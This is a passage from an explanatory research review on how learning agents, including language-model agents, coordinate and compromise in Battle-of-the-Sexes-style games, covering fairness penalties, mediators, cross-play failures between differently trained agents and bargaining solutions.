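The theorem doesn't predict this, since it suggests that private preferences can at best do no harm, and Durugkar and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. One likely reason is that the task reward is hard to find by chance. The predators got no reward until they caught the prey or ran out of time, and only 48 of the 20,736 possible four-note combinations are valid chords. A private reward can guide an agent at every step. Three of the four preferred policies in the predator game could already catch the prey, so they helped the agents learn the task more than they competed with it. But some intermediate mixtures also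 beat task-only training when the preferred policy was random, so useful guidance may not be the whole explanation.

The size of the improvement is uncertain because the best result from 34 single runs was probably partly luck. The task-only agents may also have lacked the head start that the others got from imitating their preferred policies. The experiments measured only the shared task, so they don't show whether the agents' private preferences were satisfied equally, or at all.

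### Penalising unequal attendance

A weighted sum of the two agents' rewards can't express a preference for balance over time, because each meeting adds the same amount whatever came before it. *Convex Markov Games* (Gemp, Haupt and colleagues, 2025) extended the Markov game so that an agent's score can depend on how often it is in each state over the long run. The paper applied this to the original concert game. Each agent could see both choices from the previous day. Its score was its average reward minus the squared difference between the share of days they met at Bach and the share they met at Stravinsky.

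In all ten trials, both agents ended up choosing their favourite 60% of the time, whatever had happened the day before. This is the mixed equilibrium, so they meet equally often at each concert and the penalty is zero. But each earns only 1.2, less than the 2 it would get by always conceding. The table compares this with two other arrangements.

| Behaviour | Average rewards | Penalty | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
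| Always Bach | 3, 2 | 1 | 2, 1 |
| Each favourite 60% of the time | 1.2, 1.2 | 0 | 1.2, 1.2 |
| Alternation | about 2.5 each | about 0 | about 2.5 each |

Alternation is also an equilibrium here, and agents that remember the previous day can carry it out. The penalty gives them no reason to prefer alternation to the mixed equilibrium, because failing to meet equally often at both concerts avoids the penalty just as well as meeting equally often at both. The loss-aversion term in the Battle of the Exes has the same weakness, since it is zero when neither agent gets anything.

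Independent learners might not end up where these agents did. Gemp and colleagues used a central algorithm that knew the rules of the game and adjusted both policies to reduce what either agent could gain by deviating. That algorithm can stop at an equilibrium that independent learners would move away from. For agents without memory, the fairness penalty is (*p* + *q* − 1)². When the gradient includes this penalty, any gap between *p* + *q* and 1 grows only a fifth as fast as it would without it, so gradient learners would still leave the mixed equilibrium. If the penalty had more than 1.25 times its current weight, the gap would shrink, and the learners would settle into missing each other about half the time. Strengthening the penalty could therefore leave both agents worse off than if one conceded.

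### Choosing who leads

Agents can coordinate if one moves first and the other joins it. In *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Dodwadmath and Maghsudi (2025) use a version of the concert game to show that a permanent leader always gets the larger payoff, while alternating the lead maximizes the worse-off agent's payoff. They then let a mediator, a separate learning agent, choose the leader at each step.

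The mediator uses Q-learning to choose leaders so that the lowest total reward among the agents is as high as possible. It also keeps a record of what each agent has earned, so agents can learn that leading fairly makes them more likely to lead again. This incentive disappears in the last round because there are no more turns to lead. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi therefore let the mediator transfer reward between agents at the end of an episode if the last leader acted selfishly.

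One test used a version of Chicken in which a leader that drives straight gets 7 and its follower gets 2, but if the leader brakes, both get 6. Selfish leaders that took strict turns would average 4.5 each, which is equal but less than the 6 each would get if leaders braked. With the mediator, the agents reached the highest possible reward for the worst-off agent in both the two-player and four-player versions, and came close to it in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Without the final transfer, some leaders defected in the last round. When the agents voted for a leader, they often failed to agree.

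The concert game has no equivalent of braking, so strictly taking turns already gives each agent 2.5, and a learned mediator could only match that. Both arrangements depend on followers always choosing the best immediate reply to the leader, which Dodwadmath and Maghsudi assume. That assumption already solves the coordination problem here, but under a goal penalty it would prevent coordination, because a follower's best immediate reply is to go elsewhere. The mediator also needs access to every agent's rewards.

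### Adjusting the gradient

*Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (Kim and Sycara, 2025) changes how each agent learns from its rewards without changing the rewards themselves. Each agent estimates its own expected return and the group's average expected return, then calculates a gradient for each. If the gradients are compatible, the agent follows a weighted sum of them. If they conflict, so that a small step along one would reduce the other return, the agent takes the gradient of whichever return is lower and removes the part that opposes the other gradient.

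For example, suppose an agent's own gradient is (2, 0) and the group's is (−1, 1). If the agent earns less than the average, it moves along (1, 1). A small step in this direction raises its own return and leaves the group's almost unchanged.

Kim and Sycara tested the method, FCGrad, in a version of the Coin Game where 15 out of 16 coins were green. If each agent took only its own colour, the green agent would earn 15 times as much as the red one. Evening this out lowers their combined reward, because the green agent still loses 2 whenever the red agent takes a green coin. With exactly equal rewards, each agent would earn about 0.28 points per coin, for a combined 0.56 instead of 1.

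The agents trained with FCGrad ended up with almost identical returns. Their Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same, was 0.010, compared with 0.474 for agents trained on the group's average reward and 0.509 for agents trained on their own rewards. FCGrad also produced more equal returns in Cleanup, where apples grow only if some agents clear away waste, with an average return similar to that of agents trained on the group's average reward. In Harvest, where picking too many apples stops them growing back, agents trained with an inequality penalty had a slightly lower Gini coefficient than those trained with FCGrad (0.087 against 0.093) but did poorly overall. These results are averages over four training runs.

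Kim and Sycara prove that each agent's return converges to the group's average if the gradients keep conflicting for as long as the two returns differ. They acknowledge that this condition may not hold in practice, and it doesn't in the concert game. When the pair always meets at Bach, agent 1 gets 3 and the average is 2.5, but all the gradients point towards staying at Bach. The method therefore has no conflict to act on, and agent 2 keeps conceding.

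The method could prevent the agents from coordinating. Agent 1's two gradients conflict when *q* is between 0.4 and 0.5, and agent 2's conflict when *p* is between 0.5 and 0.6. Each agent has only one probability to adjust, so removing the part of a gradient that opposes the other leaves nothing, and the agent stops updating it. With exact gradients and small steps, an untrained pair starting at (0.5, 0.5) would enter this region at once and stay there, meeting about half the time. Random variation in the rewards would probably push a real pair out of the region, but then one agent would concede.

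### What turn-taking requires

Agents can take turns only if they can use memory or a shared signal to work out whose turn it is, because otherwise each chooses with the same probabilities every round. Knowing the date would be enough if both had learned to go to Bach on even days and Stravinsky on odd ones.

Remembering the last round also works, but the agents need a rule for what to do after a mismatch. If both repeat their last choice or both switch, they miss each other again. They could both go to Bach after any mismatch, but each would have to learn the same rule. An agent that tries Stravinsky alone gets 0, so a pair that always meets at Bach can start alternating only if both change at about the same time.

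Seeing a partner move can also act as a signal. Papadopoulos and colleagues describe earlier experiments with the Battle of the Exes in which pairs of people took turns much more often when they could watch each other approach the two spots.

### Telling turn-taking from chance

In the same work, Papadopoulos and colleagues define perfect alternation as each of *n* agents winning exactly once in every *n* consecutive rounds. Their main score is an average over these stretches of *n* rounds. For each stretch, they divide the number of different agents that reached the prize by the total number of arrivals, square the result and lower it further for ties. With two agents and one winner per round, a stretch of two rounds scores 1 if the winners differ and 0.25 if they are the same.

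The table applies this score to some simple patterns of wins by agents A and B. The middle column gives the ratio of the fewest wins to the most, leaving out any agent that never won.

| Pattern of wins | Ratio of wins | Alternation score |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, A, B, and so on | 1 | 1 |
| A, B, B, A, and so on | 1 | about 0.63 |
| A fair coin picks each winner | about 1 | about 0.63 |
| A wins the first half, B the second | 1 | about 0.25 |
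| A wins every round | 1 | 0.25 |

The ratio is the same for perfect turn-taking and complete exclusion. The alternation score separates them, but it can't distinguish an orderly A, B, B, A pattern from a coin toss, and even a monopoly scores above zero. The score should therefore be compared with chance, and the Q-learners in this study scored below chance.

Some agents saw only everyone's current position, while others also saw who had won the previous round. This memory didn't solve the problem. On a score that counts only outright wins, agents without memory were 20% below chance in pairs and 92% below it in groups of ten. The score for those groups of ten is about what they would get if two agents took perfect turns and the other eight never won. With memory, groups of five were 76% below chance, but groups of ten were only 10% below.

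An agent that knows who won the last round can follow a fixed rotation, in which agent 2 always follows agent 1, agent 3 follows agent 2, and so on. The agents with memory could therefore have represented perfect turn-taking, but they didn't learn it. This may be because each round was a separate episode. An agent that holds back gets 0 now and benefits only when its turn comes in a later round. If its value estimates ignored rewards after the end of each episode, as they usually do in Q-learning, it couldn't have learned that holding back leads to that later win. The ordinary Q-learners that reliably learned to take turns in the Battle of the Exes gave the next round almost as much weight as the current one.

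## What happens when agents trained apart meet with different aims or ideas of fairness?

Most of the pairs described so far trained together, so both agents had learned the same convention before testing. Researchers call testing agents with their training partners self-play. In cross-play, they pair agents from separate training runs.

Agents can score much lower in cross-play than in self-play. Suppose many pairs learn the original concert game separately, and half settle on Bach and half on Stravinsky. In self-play every pair meets every time, and the agents average 2.5. In cross-play, half of the new pairs combine an agent that always goes to Bach with one that always goes to Stravinsky. These pairs never meet, so the average falls to 1.25. The selfish contract negotiators trained by Sunder and colleagues had a similar problem with partners they hadn't trained with.

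### Symmetric and asymmetric bargaining problems

Stastny and colleagues divide bargaining problems, in which the players rank the best equilibria in conflicting ways, into symmetric and asymmetric games. A game is symmetric if, whenever the agents can get the rewards (*a*, *b*), they can also get (*b*, *a*). The original concert game is symmetric, so impartial designers could all choose the shared fair coin. They acknowledge that ordinary training would fail in cross-play in this game too.

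Stastny and colleagues' main example is the asymmetric concert game described earlier, which pays (4, 1) at Bach and (2, 2) at Stravinsky. Bach gives the higher total payoff, while Stravinsky gives the higher minimum. Two designers could therefore each choose a reasonable welfare function, train their agents on it and still produce agents that never choose the same concert. The researchers call this normative disagreement.

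They also list a fourth welfare function, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. It picks the Pareto-optimal outcome at which both agents get the same fraction of the most they could possibly gain. If *M_1* and *M_2* are the highest rewards each agent could get, the solution satisfies

(*V_1* − *d_1*) / (*V_2* − *d_2*) = (*M_1* − *d_1*) / (*M_2* − *d_2*).

In the asymmetric game, the agents can gain at most 4 and 2. A fair coin gives them 3 and 1.5 on average, which is 75% of the maximum for each, so the coin is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. It is also the Nash solution. The two solutions agree because the game is asymmetric only in scale. Halving agent 1's rewards gives (2, 1) and (1, 2), which is symmetric. Designers who refuse to compare one agent's points with the other's therefore have little to disagree about in this game.

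The rules' recommendations differ more if a Stravinsky meeting gives agent 1 a reward of 1 instead of 2. For both games, the table shows the share of meetings at Bach that each rule recommends and the average rewards.

| Rule | Stravinsky pays (2, 2) | Stravinsky pays (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 100%: 4, 1 | 100%: 4, 1 |
| Nash | 50%: 3, 1.5 | 83%: 3.5, 1.17 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 50%: 3, 1.5 | 60%: 2.8, 1.4 |
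| Minimum | 0%: 2, 2 | 25%: 1.75, 1.75 |

The table also shows why someone might prefer Kalai-Smorodinsky to Nash. If agent 1's reward for a Stravinsky meeting rises from 1 to 2, its average falls from 3.5 to 3 under the Nash solution, while both agents gain under Kalai-Smorodinsky. But under Kalai-Smorodinsky, unlike Nash, removing an outcome nobody chose can change the choice.

### An agent that anticipates its partner's learning

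Stastny and colleagues tested two training methods that were already known to produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The first, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), adds a term to ordinary gradient ascent. If each policy is a single probability, as in one round of the concert game, agent 1 changes *p* in proportion to

∂*V_1*/∂*p* + η × (∂*V_1*/∂*q*) × (∂²*V_2*/∂*p*∂*q*).

The first term is agent 1's ordinary gradient. The second estimates how agent 1 can benefit from agent 2's next update. It multiplies what agent 1 gains when *q* rises by how much a higher *p* increases agent 2's incentive to raise *q*. Here η is the step size that agent 1 expects agent 2 to use.

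With the original payoffs of 3 and 2, agent 1's total is 5*q* − 2 + 5η(5*p* − 2). At (0.7, 0.35), an ordinary learner in agent 1's place first moves slightly towards Stravinsky. With η = 0.2, the extra term 5η(5*p* − 2) adds 1.5, so agent 1 moves towards Bach at once and relies on agent 2 to follow.

This can backfire when both agents do it. When each agent is at its own favourite, agent 1's total is −2 + 15η. If η is above 0.13, this total is positive, so agent 1 stays at Bach, and agent 2 stays at Stravinsky for the same reason. Ordinary gradient learners would both start to move towards the other's favourite. An untrained pair at (0.5, 0.5) with exact gradients and η = 0.2 would move straight to this deadlock. Random variation would often tip the pair towards one concert first, but a larger η increases the number of starting points that end in deadlock.

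Stastny and colleagues applied LOLA to the repeated game, in which agents remember the previous round, and most pairs that trained together coordinated.

### Tit-for-tat with a chosen welfare function

The second method extends approximate Markov tit-for-tat, the rule Lerer and Peysakhovich used for their Coin Game agents. Under this rule, an agent stops cooperating for a while once its partner has gained too much by cheating. Lerer and Peysakhovich always trained the cooperative policies to maximise the sum of the rewards, but Stastny and colleagues let the designer choose which welfare function to maximise. Their agents also punish with a policy that minimises the partner's reward, whereas the earlier agents punished with a selfish policy. At each step, the agent compares what its partner earned with what the partner would have earned by cooperating. If it has to punish, it simulates the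 next 20 steps to decide how long the punishment must last.

Some agents maximised the sum of the agents' rewards, while others maximised an inequity-averse function, which subtracts a penalty for the gap between the agents' recent rewards. In the asymmetric concert game, maximising the sum leads to Bach, while maximising the inequity-averse function leads to Stravinsky.

### How well did agents trained apart cooperate?

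Stastny and colleagues used a normalised score to compare games with different payoffs. For each welfare function in the experiment, they divided the pair's gain over failed cooperation by the largest possible gain, then took the highest result. A pair scores 1 if its behaviour is optimal under any one of the functions.

Agents trained apart usually still cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the original Coin Game, which each have one obvious cooperative outcome. In the two asymmetric games, their scores fell slightly when both followed the same welfare function and sharply when they followed different ones.

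*Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a March 2021 working draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, reports average rewards per round for the asymmetric concert game over 40 training runs.

| Pair | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Two LOLA agents | 2.69, 1.34 | 1.30, 0.70 |
| Two tit-for-tat agents, both using the sum | 3.97, 1.01 | 3.87, 0.97 |
| Two tit-for-tat agents, both inequity-averse | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.00, 2.00 |
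| Two tit-for-tat agents, one of each kind | – | 0.00, 0.00 |

On the normalised scale, the tit-for-tat pairs average about 0.97, 1 and 0 in cross-play. The mixed pair stays at about 0 because the method punishes a partner only when that partner profits from deviating, and a partner that goes to the other concert earns nothing. Each agent therefore keeps going to its own concert for the whole episode.

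The LOLA averages imply that the agents met in about 90% of rounds in self-play but only 45% in cross-play, slightly below the 50% expected if each agent tossed its own fair coin. No designer had given these agents a welfare function, yet some runs settled on Bach, some on Stravinsky and some on alternation, which are the outcomes that the sum, the inequity-averse function and the Nash product select. Random differences between training runs can therefore look like a disagreement about fairness.

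The second asymmetric game is a variant of the Coin Game. A Cooperation coin rewards the agents only if both step on it together, and one of them benefits more from it. A Disagreement coin is available only to the agent of the same colour. Always sharing the Cooperation coin gives the highest total reward, but a designer who cares about equality would also let the disadvantaged agent take a Disagreement coin occasionally. An agent trained to maximise the total reward sometimes treated taking that coin as cheating and punished the other agent for it.

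The table gives the normalised cross-play scores for tit-for-tat agents in this game. "Both" means an agent that accepts either welfare function.

| First agent | Second agent: sum | Second agent: inequity-averse | Second agent: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequity-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Two agents with different welfare functions score 0.12 in one arrangement and 0.92 when they swap functions. A likely explanation is that the first agent benefits more from the Cooperation coin. When it maximises the sum of rewards, it punishes a partner that wants a fairer split. After the swap, it would tolerate its partner taking an extra coin, but the partner doesn't try to. If this explanation is right, different ideas of fairness cause trouble only when each agent holds the one that favours itself, which is also the one its designer has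 most reason to choose.

The scores probably understate how often agents fail in practice. Stastny and colleagues chose the training settings that worked best in self-play, and they discarded runs in which training on the sum produced agents that went to Stravinsky. Two companies that had agreed to maximise the sum could still end up with incompatible agents if neither noticed such a run.

### Accepting more than one idea of fairness

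As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues propose an agent that has a set of acceptable welfare functions and starts with one of them. If its partner seems to follow a different welfare function, the agent draws again from its set. It punishes only if no difference in welfare functions explains the partner's behaviour, so it's less likely to mistake a different idea of fairness for cheating.

In the asymmetric concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents had no acceptable function in common. If both agents accept the same two functions and choose between them with equal probability, they have a 1/2 chance of matching at each attempt and need only two attempts on average. With ten shared functions, they would need ten attempts on average, so Stastny and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the functions a partner is likely to use.

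An agent might instead give more weight to its own favourite. If each agent draws its favourite 90% of the time, they match only 18% of the time and need between five and six attempts on average. If agent 1 does this but agent 2 draws evenly, they still need an average of two attempts, but agent 1's favourite is chosen 90% of the time.

The less flexible agent has the greatest advantage when it refuses to compromise at all. In their draft, Stastny and colleagues let two agents announce the sets of functions they would accept before playing the asymmetric concert game. If the sets overlap, the agents choose at random from the overlap. The table includes only the four cases in which each agent either insists on its favourite function or accepts both.

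| | Agent 2 insists on equality | Agent 2 accepts both |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 insists on the sum** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Agent 1 accepts both** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

If agent 2 insists, agent 1 does better by accepting both, because it gets 2 instead of 0. If agent 2 accepts both, agent 1 does better by insisting, because it gets 4 instead of 3. Agent 2 faces the same choice. Two flexible agents do well, but each designer would then gain by making its own agent rigid. The designers therefore have another bargaining problem, over whose agent should be flexible.

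A designer who doesn't know whether the other agent will insist can compare the expected payoffs of insisting and accepting both. If agent 2 insists with probability *r*, agent 1 averages 4(1 − *r*) by insisting and 2*r* + 3(1 − *r*) by accepting both, so accepting both is better when *r* is above 1/3. The threshold for agent 2 is also 1/3. If each designer makes its agent insist with probability 1/3, neither gains by changing alone, and the agents fail to agree one time in nine. They average 2.67 and 1.33, compared with 3 and 1.5 if both always accepted both.

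The published paper claims that when an agent accepts more functions, neither side is worse off. That is true against a rigid partner, but in these figures, agent 1's average against a flexible partner falls from 4 to 3 when agent 1 starts accepting both functions.

Stastny and colleagues give a general reason for the trade-off. Suppose agent 1 insists on Bach in the repeated game and agent 2 insists on Stravinsky, each playing its part of an equilibrium. Agent 1 can't average more than 2, because otherwise it would have a reason to abandon the Stravinsky equilibrium. Likewise, agent 2 can't average more than 1. An agent that did better against every reasonable partner would have to give up its place in an equilibrium, and some partner could then exploit it. Stastny and colleagues state the limit for any two policies that maximise different welfare functions, but the argument works only when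 each agent insists on the function that favours it.

Designers could avoid the problem by agreeing on a welfare function in advance. Stastny and colleagues expect this to be easy in small games but hard in complex ones, where two systems trained for the same purpose can still differ in many details.

### Partners with hidden tastes

Tit-for-tat agents need to know their partner's rewards, but an agent usually doesn't know a stranger's rewards. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) developed a method for this case, Hidden-Utility Self-Play, in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*.

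One study used Overcooked, a game in which two players share a kitchen and earn rewards for serving soup. In one kitchen, the players can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes, but the tomatoes are further away. An older method first trained a varied pool of partners and then trained a final agent to work with all of them. Every partner in the pool had learned to make onion soup because that was the quickest way to earn the game's reward. When the final agent met someone who wanted to make tomato soup, it added onions to the pot and ruined the order.

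In Hidden-Utility Self-Play, each partner in the pool has its own hidden reward function, a weighted sum of events such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, with weights drawn at random. Yu and colleagues train each partner on its hidden reward alongside a second agent that receives the ordinary game reward. They remove partners that behave too much alike, then train a new agent to maximize the game reward when playing with the rest.

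The resulting agents earned more reward than agents trained with earlier methods when they played with models of human behaviour, with hand-written policies and with real people, who also rated them as more helpful. Yu and colleagues also prove that for any fixed policy there is a hidden reward function that would make that policy part of an equilibrium. The method can therefore represent any partner that follows a fixed policy, but the proof doesn't cover a partner that adapts to the agent.

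The trained agent learns what this report calls concession. When a partner insists on tomatoes, the agent goes along because a finished tomato soup earns it more reward than a ruined one. The partner's hidden reward is not part of the agent's own reward in training, so the agent has no reason to satisfy the partner's taste unless doing so helps it serve soup.

### The same goal with different training rewards

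Partners can also have different rewards even when their designers want the same thing. In the cooking game Overcooked, an agent rewarded only for a finished soup may take a long time to discover how to make one, so designers often add smaller rewards for intermediate steps. This is called reward shaping, and two companies could easily do it differently. *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (Powell, Yu and Tokekar, 2026) studied such partners in this game.

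Their shaping rewards covered six things, including putting an ingredient in a pot, picking up a dish and standing near a pot, each with a weight between 0 and 10. Powell and colleagues chose ten sets of weights, trained a population of varied agents on each set, and trained one additional agent per population to work well with its members. At test time, the ten additional agents voted on every action. Their partners had trained separately, with randomly chosen weights.

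Powell and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the ten sets: spreading the weights evenly over the whole range, using a small neural network to predict which weights would lead to the most soup, asking a language model for suggestions, and drawing weights at random. The table gives the average reward for the shared goal in three kitchens, excluding the shaping rewards.

| Method | Random3 | Random0_Medium | Unident_S |
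|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread weights | 131.4 | 58.7 | 69.7 |
| Weights chosen by prediction | 123.2 | 59.3 | 78.5 |
| Weights chosen by a language model | 104.1 | 47.1 | 72.5 |
| Random weights | 85.6 | 49.3 | 54.2 |
| Ten votes, same weights | 67.4 | 36.2 | 35.8 |
| One agent, standard weights | 20.6 | 15.0 | 22.5 |
| Hidden-Utility Self-Play | 26.8 | 14.8 | 24.9 |

The best method in each kitchen scored between 64% and 119% higher than ten voting agents that had all trained with the same weights. Both groups used ten populations and a vote, so the comparison is fair. In the first kitchen, voting alone more than tripled the score of a single agent, without any variation in the weights.

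The low scores for Hidden-Utility Self-Play are harder to interpret because the method produces only one agent. The closest comparison is the single agent with standard weights, which scored about the same. A vote among several Hidden-Utility agents might have done much better.

Greater variety didn't always help. Random weights varied the most on average but did worse than evenly spread ones, because some of the random sets were nearly identical. The weights chosen by prediction covered only 63% of the possible range but still did well, probably because they produced more competent agents.

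Different reward shaping can also change a partner's goal. A partner that earns a large reward for standing near a pot may learn to stay there instead of serving soup. The two agents then no longer share a goal, even though their designers do, and a low score may occur because the partner has little incentive to finish the task.

### Learning to make binding agreements

So far the agents have had to infer what their partner would do. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, let agents make agreements that the environment enforces. Each step has three stages:

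1. Every agent proposes an action for itself.
2. Every agent sees all the proposals and accepts or rejects the combined plan.
3. If all accept, they must carry out the plan. Otherwise, each chooses its action freely.

Each agent maximises its own reward, but its training accounts for how its proposals affect whether others accept. An optional term penalises proposals that would leave any agent worse off than no agreement would. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents trained this way learned to propose and accept cooperation, while ordinary independent learners betrayed each other. The agents trained this way also rejected the plan when a partner proposed betrayal.

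Another of their experiments matches the goal-penalty model described earlier. Two agents choose between giving way and insisting. If exactly one gives way, it loses 1 and its partner gains 2. Otherwise both get 0. Dividing these payoffs by 2 gives the concert game with a penalty weight of *c* = 0.5. The model predicts that neither agent will give way in a single round, but that both can gain by taking turns.

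The results fit that prediction. A one-step agreement can't help both agents, since one of them has to lose. Zhu and colleagues therefore allowed agreements that covered several steps, and the agents learned to take turns over a 16-step game, which lets each average 0.5 per step. Enforcement matters because an agent that has already had its turn would otherwise do better by refusing to give way. The experiment used only one penalty weight, so it doesn't show whether turn-taking would stop at *c* = 1.

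Binding agreements help less with the original concert game. If each agent proposes its own favourite, the combined plan sends them to different concerts, and both have reason to reject it. The agents now need to coordinate their proposals, as they previously needed to coordinate their actions. The extra training term doesn't favour one concert over the other either, since both agents do better meeting at either one than missing each other.

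### A mediator that doesn't know the rewards

A mediator could choose the compromise, but the usual bargaining solutions require it to know how much each agent values each outcome, which agents may be unable or unwilling to reveal. In *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities*, Gupta, Karabag and colleagues (2025) assume that the mediator knows only which direction each agent would like to move from the current proposal. The mediator can estimate an agent's preferred direction by suggesting small changes and asking the agent whether each is an improvement.

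In one example, two agents choose a number *x* between 0 and 1. Agent 1 wants 0 and has a cost of *x*², while agent 2 wants 1 and has a cost of (*x* − 1)². Each has a cost of 1 if they fail to agree. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are both *x* = 0.5. If agent 1's cost is *x*⁴ instead, agent 1 still ranks the numbers in the same order, but the Nash solution moves to about 0.60 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution to about 0.62. Agent 1 gets a worse outcome because someone wrote the same preferences as a different cost function. Reward shaping can cause this kind of distortion.

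The agents' preferred directions are the same in both versions, so a mediator given only directions can't tell the two versions apart. Gupta and colleagues use this to prove that no such mediator can always find the Nash or the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Giving both directions equal weight doesn't work either, because agent 1's pull towards 0 cancels agent 2's pull towards 1 and the proposal stays where it started.

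Their solution weights each agent's direction by the distance between the current proposal and that agent's favourite. In the example, the mediator changes *x* by α(1 − 2*x*), where α is the step size. Starting at 0.2 with α = 0.25, the proposal moves to 0.35, then 0.425, then 0.4625, and approaches 0.5. Gupta and colleagues prove that the method reaches an efficient compromise if the agents' costs are smooth and curve upwards strongly enough. Rescaling an agent's costs does not change the result, as long as the order of its preferences stays the same.

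The method gains this stability by ignoring how strongly each agent prefers one outcome to another. If it were used to set the share of meetings at Bach, it would recommend 50% whether the payoffs were (4, 1) and (1, 2) or (100, 1) and (1, 2). The concert game doesn't meet the conditions of the proof, but the update rule still gives 50%.

An agent can still gain by lying about its favourite number. If negative numbers were allowed, agent 1 could claim to want −1 and answer every question as if that were true. The mediator would then settle on 0, the number agent 1 actually wants.

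## Do language-model agents compromise with partners who want something else?

The agents described so far got their preferences from a reward function and adjusted their policies over many rounds of training. A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text, usually gets its preferences from its prompt, the written instructions it receives before acting. The prompt may contain a table of points or a persona, a short description of the character the model should play. The model can then adapt during the conversation because each new prompt includes the history so far, but its parameters usually stay the same.

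Learning rates therefore matter less here, and earlier training matters more. Developers have already trained the model on human writing, and often on ratings of its answers. It may tend to agree from the start, and it may have learned the concert game from textbooks.

### Two foragers and a predator

In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of language-model agents a task that 764 people had already done. An agent chooses one of nine locations on a line that leads towards a predator. Location *L* is worth *L*² points, so the one nearest the predator is worth 81, but the risk of attack also rises with *L*, and an attack loses the agent 10 points. The agents know the rewards but have to learn the risks from experience.

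Each agent first played 120 rounds alone, then 60 with a partner. In the paired rounds, it predicted its partner's choice and then made its own. Both agents then moved to the midpoint of their choices, rounded up, and each received the outcome there. If they chose 3 and 7, for example, both moved to 5 and each either gained 25 points or lost 10.

All 800 agents were copies of one model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Without personas, the copies differed in their attitude to risk only about half as much as people do, so Okada and colleagues gave each agent one of three personas: risky, neutral or averse. They formed 100 pairs of each of the four types in the table. The last column shows how much weight an agent gave its partner's expected choice, as estimated with a statistical model, where 0 means ignoring the partner and 1 means matching it.

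| Pair | Average choices alone | Average joint location | Points per round for each | Weight on partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky and risky | 7.2, 7.2 | 7.1 | 15.7 | 0.31 |
| Risky and neutral | 7.2, 4.4 | 6.0 | 15.8 | 0.00 |
| Risky and averse | 7.2, 3.2 | 5.9 | 15.9 | 0.12 |
| Averse and neutral | 3.0, 4.5 | 4.3 | 11.5 | 0.39 |

On average, the agents in a pair moved towards each other, as people do. The more cautious agent moved about 0.67 steps forward and the bolder one 0.36 steps back. In human pairs, the bolder person moved more (0.54 steps) than the cautious one (0.34 steps). Some of the movement in both groups may be chance, because Okada and colleagues used the same rounds to decide who was cautious and to set the starting point. An agent or person who happened to choose low locations in those rounds would probably choose higher ones later, even without a partner.

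The conflict is mild under the midpoint rule because the agents always meet and receive the same points, so they disagree only about how much risk to take. The rule also gives them a reason to exaggerate. If an agent wants to reach location 7 and its partner picks 3, its best choice is 9, which puts the midpoint at 6. About 25% of the agents seemed to pull away from their partners, compared with 18% of people.

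### Why the cautious agents moved more

Most of the agents that moved towards a partner earned more points by doing so, which may explain why they moved. Agents with the averse persona earned 7.7 points per round alone and about twice as many, 15.9, when a risky partner pulled them forward. The risky agents' score rose from 14.7 to 15.9. Only the neutral agents paired with averse ones scored lower, by 0.6 points.

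The wording of the averse persona may have added to this. It defined the best choice as the one with the highest average payoff, which isn't risk aversion. Okada and colleagues had tried two personas with instructions to avoid risk, but those agents stayed at location 1 in every round. An agent that followed the chosen persona literally should have moved forward once it saw that the middle of the line had higher payoffs, whatever its partner wanted.

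The low weights fit this reading. They averaged 0.21 for agents and 0.34 for people, and were lowest in the two kinds of pair whose tastes differed most. Okada and colleagues conclude that the agents were more likely to compromise when doing so raised their own rewards. They connect this with earlier evidence from Akata and colleagues (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) that language-model agents overvalue self-interest.

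### Did the agents respond to each other's moves?

Okada and colleagues also tested whether compromise built up move by move. Their regression predicts how far a person or agent will shift in the next round, based on their current distance from their partner and the partner's last shift. People moved back by 0.37 steps for every step they were ahead of their partner, while agents moved back by 0.08. People also tended to reciprocate by stepping back when a partner behind them stepped forward, which closed the gap from both sides. People's coefficient for this response was −0.15, and the agents' was −0.02, too small to distinguish from zero.

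The human result is less secure than it looks, because random variation could have produced part of it. Suppose two people ignore each other, and each picks locations that vary randomly around a fixed favourite. Someone who has just gone further forward than usual will probably choose a lower location next time. If both people's choices vary equally widely, the same regression gives −0.67 for distance and −0.33 for the partner's last shift. The result for the agents is more secure, because random variation would also have made their coefficients more negative, and they were still close to zero.

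How the agents assigned credit and blame doesn't explain their behaviour either. After each round, every agent divided the credit or blame between itself and its partner, and 74% of these splits were equal. People who gave their partner more weight also judged shared outcomes less selfishly, but among the agents this link disappeared once the analysis controlled for the distance between the partners.

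### The concert game by model, language and personality

*FAIRGAME* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) used the concert game, where disagreement can leave the agents with nothing, unlike in the foraging task. If both agents chose the same concert, the one who preferred it received 10 and the other received 7. If they chose different concerts, both received nothing. Two copies of the same model played ten rounds without exchanging messages. Each copy's prompt included the payoffs, the history of play and an instruction to be "cooperative" or "selfish", but not its partner's instruction.

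Over ten rounds, an agent that always concedes earns 70 and its partner earns 100. If the two alternate perfectly, each earns 85. At the mixed equilibrium, where each agent picks its favourite 59% of the time, each earns 41 on average. If both always pick their favourites, both earn 0.

The experiments ran in February 2025 with four models that newer ones have since replaced. All of them coordinated better as the rounds went on, but they started and finished at very different levels:

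| Model | First round | Last rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Fairly well matched | Almost perfectly matched |
| GPT-4o | Mostly mismatched | Moderately matched |
| Mistral Large | Mostly mismatched | Moderately mismatched |
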